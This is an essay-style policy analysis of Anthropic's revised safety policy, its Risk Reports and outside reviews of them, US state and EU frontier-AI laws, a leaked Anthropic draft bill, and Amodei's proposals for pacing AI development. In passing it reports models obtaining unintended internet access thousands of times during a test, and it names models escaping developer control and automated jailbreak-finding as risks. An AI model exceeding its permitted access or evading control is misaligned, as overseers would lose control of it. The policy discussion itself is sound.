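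GovAI's analysts began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and that other companies would use the change as an excuse. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a commitment it would not keep. They also thought that, since Anthropic blamed a collective problem, it should campaign harder for regulation.

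### The first tests of the new policy

The value of version 3.0 depends heavily on whether its Risk Reports are accurate. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research.

The August report drew a more favourable response. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026* he admitted he had been wrong, because Anthropic had disclosed alarming things it could have kept quiet. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its AI research threshold.

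According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic publicly reported that the acceleration was less than a factor of two. METR, which had seen the private version of the report, thought the public version understated the acceleration and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

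On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had now met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Under version 2.2, crossing a threshold like this would have called for much stronger security, and a pause if that security was not ready. Under version 3.0, it mainly commits Anthropic to pursuing the relevant goals in its Roadmap. The company was still "evaluating the implications" when it filed the amendment. Anthropic therefore dropped the pause commitment less than nine months before it might have had real consequences. Karnofsky could reply that Anthropic could report the crossing frankly because so little depended on it. He may be right, but the report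 is also less useful as a safeguard for the same reason.

The Roadmap has had at least one clear success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks. The system was meant to match or exceed the combined findings of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to break the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

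Then, on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This counts against the prediction that without a commitment, Anthropic would never hold back. Mowshowitz had promised to publicly admit he was wrong if the company paused for an extended period at real cost. It is too early to know whether this pause will qualify. The pause is also narrower than the old commitment, which covered training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he wants to slow it down.

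### Other companies, and what watching can achieve

Anthropic's candour makes its record look worse than those of companies that disclose less. The best comparison I know of covers different promises, the eight voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero may reflect secrecy rather than neglect, since companies have good reasons to keep security measures quiet, but an outsider could not have confirmed that most of them were keeping this promise.

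All this supports Amodei's premise but suggests he put the problem too narrowly. Some failures fit his picture of companies that no one is watching. Nobody noticed the missing classifiers for eleven months, and Mowshowitz points to a test in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Good intentions would not have been enough in either case. Outside scrutiny helps with this kind of problem, as METR showed when it compared the public and private accounts of Anthropic's research.

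Anthropic publicly announced the end of its pause commitment and explained why. METR could examine the company's evidence but had no power to keep the old rule in force. A law would have to provide both the scrutiny and the power to enforce the rule.

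## Can a law built on these policies be enforced?

By late 2026, California, New York and Illinois had all enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union had related rules. Under the state laws, a government can punish a company for hiding, breaking or lying about its safety policy, but it can do much less about a policy that is simply weak.

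### What the laws require

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law is close to what Anthropic wanted in 2024. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

Each of these companies must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The framework must explain how the company sets its capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it protects model weights and how it handles risks from models it uses internally. But the law does not set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough.

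Companies must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, the period Anthropic had asked for in the dispute over SB 1047. The law protects whistleblowers and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed this ban and brought the law close to California's, though New York gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315.

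The EU's AI Act is binding, and companies can show they comply with it by signing a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise to develop or release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This resembles the pause commitment that Anthropic later dropped from its policy. Each company still writes its own test for acceptable risk, but a European regulator can find the test inadequate and, as a last resort, order a model off the market.

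| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code of practice and AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What must the company disclose? | A public framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same | A framework and model reports for the EU's AI Office, with public summaries where necessary |
| Must it follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has signed the code |
| Who may change the framework? | The company, which must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days | The company, on similar terms | The company, which must give the AI Office the new version |
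| Who enforces the rules? | The state attorney general | The state attorney general | The European Commission, through the AI Office, since August 2026 |
| What is the largest fine? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. California can fine a company with $10 billion in annual revenue at most $1 million for a single violation, or 0.01% of that revenue, while the EU could fine it $300 million. A company that would lose weeks of sales by delaying a release until its safeguards were ready might find it cheaper to pay the California fine. Bad publicity and the threat of fines for repeated violations probably deter companies more than any single fine does.

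### A company can obey a weak rule

The main objection to the state laws is that each company writes its own standard, so it can comply with a poor one. The same objection applied to Anthropic's 2024 proposals.

Suppose a company's framework requires security against state-backed hackers before it releases a model with a certain dangerous capability. In March, its tests suggest that its next model will have that capability by June. In May, the company rewrites the framework so that ordinary security is enough, and publishes the change with an honest explanation. It releases the model in June. The attorney general has no case under SB 53, because the company followed the framework in force and told the truth about it.

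Anthropic's revisions show that this is a realistic worry. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company narrowed its security standard. SB 53 was not yet in force, but it would have allowed the change, though it might have required Anthropic to explain it more fully.

A law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" for legal purposes, separate from its RSP. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, complains that this document is weaker than the RSP and contains no binding provisions on the internal use of models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic has found many of its own rules unworkable, so its wish for flexibility is understandable, but a state may not be able to enforce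 the promises that won the company public trust.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) gives the best reply. It proposed a law much like SB 53 two months before Newsom signed that bill. Each large developer would publish its framework and certify that it was complying. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower laws would protect an employee who exposed the lie. Anthropic pointed out that the leading companies already published such policies voluntarily, and that under a law these disclosures "could not be withdrawn in the future" as models became more powerful.

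Requiring disclosure is a real gain, since a company under commercial pressure can no longer stop disclosing its commitments. But the law doesn't make the commitments themselves permanent, so the company can still withdraw them as long as it discloses that too.

Disclosure also lets outsiders catch a company breaking its commitments. In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity abilities as "High", and its framework appeared to require extra safeguards to keep such a model from acting against its developers' wishes. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

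The Midas Project could make this accusation only because OpenAI had published both its rules and its rating of the model. Whether or not a court would accept OpenAI's reading of those rules, a company that writes its own rules can write them vaguely and explain later what it meant. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and a legislature could tell them to read safety frameworks the same way.

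### Amodei asks for more than transparency

In 2024 Amodei thought it was too soon for prescriptive rules like those for aircraft, but less than two years later he asked for them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he wrote that transparency had been the right approach while the nature of the risks was unclear, and that Anthropic had helped to pass all three state laws for this reason. He changed his mind mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed that frontier models posed serious risks to cybersecurity. He thought biological risks might soon follow.

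He now wanted something like the US Federal Aviation Administration. Models above a certain amount of computing power would have to be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could do the testing, or the government could authorise and inspect private evaluators. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Companies would also have to meet strong security standards.

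This addresses the central objection because someone other than the developer would judge whether the model was safe enough. Even if a company rewrote its framework the week before a release, that judge could still find the model unsafe.

It also brings back the problem that had made Amodei wary of detailed rules. In a footnote, he wrote that when Anthropic gave itself a rigid list of safety requirements, it was very likely to devote 95% of its compliance effort to minor ones and to discover that some of the biggest risks were not on the list. He said Anthropic had seen this several times with its RSP, and that a law would be much harder to correct.

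The 95% figure is illustrative, but the concern is serious. His proposal partly addresses it by naming the dangers in law and leaving the tests to evaluators, who can update them. It would still miss a danger outside the four named, and evaluators would face the same ambiguous results that Anthropic cited when it dropped its pause commitment. Moving the decision to a government agency removes the company's conflict of interest but doesn't make the science clearer, so the law has to specify what happens when nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous.

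Three months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) addressed a different weakness, that outsiders often cannot see whether a company is keeping its word. Amodei proposed that independent evaluators such as METR work inside each frontier company with access similar to an employee's, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. They would check whether the company was following its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic immediately committed to this and called on governments to require other frontier companies to do the same. Such evaluators might well have noticed the missing classifiers that Anthropic overlooked for eleven months.

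### The leaked bill

Anthropic had meanwhile turned some of its June proposals into a draft bill and shared it with a few congressional offices. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes its main provisions:

- The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.
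- The danger had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. No other agency or official could suspend a model.
- Evaluators would register with the department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The company under evaluation could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result.
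- Federal law would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the thresholds by pointing out that they came from California law. The numbers are the same, but SB 53 uses them to define the dangers that a company must plan for, while the draft bill made them part of what the government had to prove before it could stop a model.

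The draft bill therefore reversed the burden of proof in Anthropic's old policy, which had led the company to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model was dangerous. Under the draft, a court would have had no grounds to block Opus 4 on the same evidence. The draft also fits badly with Amodei's comparison to aircraft, because a manufacturer must show that a new airliner is safe before it can carry passengers.

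Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Shakeel Hashim, writing for the publication Transformer, argued that Anthropic's version made dangerous models much harder to block and set no standards or licensing for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected that, without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

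Cimino's reply appears at length in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He promised to rewrite the section on state law to make clear that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He was also open to revising the thresholds. He defended a meaningful legal test for blocking as protection against abuse, but agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used".

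Abuse is a fair concern, because a government that can stop a company's main product can also threaten to do so for political reasons. Mowshowitz also takes this seriously, noting that the draft would have let a court issue a temporary order without first notifying the company. But he thinks the government should be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. If a mistake could be irreversible, that sequence seems better, provided the company can get a quick hearing.

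The plan to override state laws is harder to defend. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the companion to Amodei's essay, had opposed any override unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. Mowshowitz did not think the draft was clearly better than no federal law, because it would have displaced so much state law.

### Should a regulated company draft its own rules?

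The leak strengthened an older suspicion about Amodei's whole approach. When a company's policy serves as a prototype for regulation, the company does much of the early design of a law it will have to obey.

Critics suspect Anthropic of opposite kinds of self-interest. One suspicion is that it wants rules that are too heavy for other companies. David Sacks, a technology investor who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was using fear to obtain rules that would hurt its smaller competitors. By August 2026 he was saying that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences and are known for slow bureaucracy.

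Amodei told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are consistent with this on paper, since their main duties begin at $500 million in revenue. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether these exemptions spare them the cost of compliance. Even so, Anthropic's support for the exemptions suggests that it isn't trying to crush start-ups.

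The other suspicion is that Anthropic wants rules that are too light for itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and wants people to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. Exempting small companies doesn't address this suspicion, and the leaked draft made it more plausible, because its high bar for blocking models and its use of evaluators paid by the company would have suited any large developer.

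Amodei has a partial answer in Anthropic's record. In an October reply to Calvin, he wrote that the company had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed, at a time when supporting regulation was politically dangerous. He admitted that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better, and thought something would be wrong if a company its size did not face harsh criticism almost daily.

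This makes it hard to believe that Anthropic supports regulation only as a commercial scheme. But good motives are a poor reason to let a company settle the details, as Amodei's own argument against self-regulation implies. Companies know things about their models that legislators need to hear. But Anthropic's draft was weakest on who bears the burden of proof, who picks and pays the evaluators, and who can change the rules, and these are the choices that most need to be made by someone independent.

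### The November proposal

Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, corrected several of the draft's faults. It appeared on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. He again wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

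The essay outlines a law with five elements. Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and evaluators would work inside every frontier company. A speed limit would prevent AI systems from improving their successors without human involvement. The fifth element would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

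Under Amodei's proposal, the government would enforce the if-then commitment. He wants officials to block new models that "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security", according to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*. They could stop training and internal use as well as commercial releases, under a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders endorsed a similar principle, writing that progress past each threshold should require showing that the safeguards are sufficient. Their wording puts the burden of proof on the developer more clearly than Amodei's does.

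Amodei also changed his emphasis on state law, writing that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with this and with Amodei's view that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. That last rule would help with weak frameworks, though only after harm had occurred, because a company that had fully followed its own poor standard would still be liable if it had failed to take reasonable care.

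The proposal is only an outline, and the leaked draft showed how much a principle can be weakened when it is put into legal language. The proposal may also not become law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to regulate AI, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thought that some Republicans might now cooperate.

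As he had with the RSP, Amodei paired the proposed law with voluntary first steps. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model in research on more capable ones. Amodei would like the law to set this waiting period at perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let an agency lengthen it.

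In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations of models separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, the waiting periods will delay it by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

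Amodei rejects a halt partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as writing that even the six-week delay was "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A wait of 60 to 90 days after every new model could use up most of that lead, so Anthropic is offering about a fifth of what it wants the law to require of everyone.
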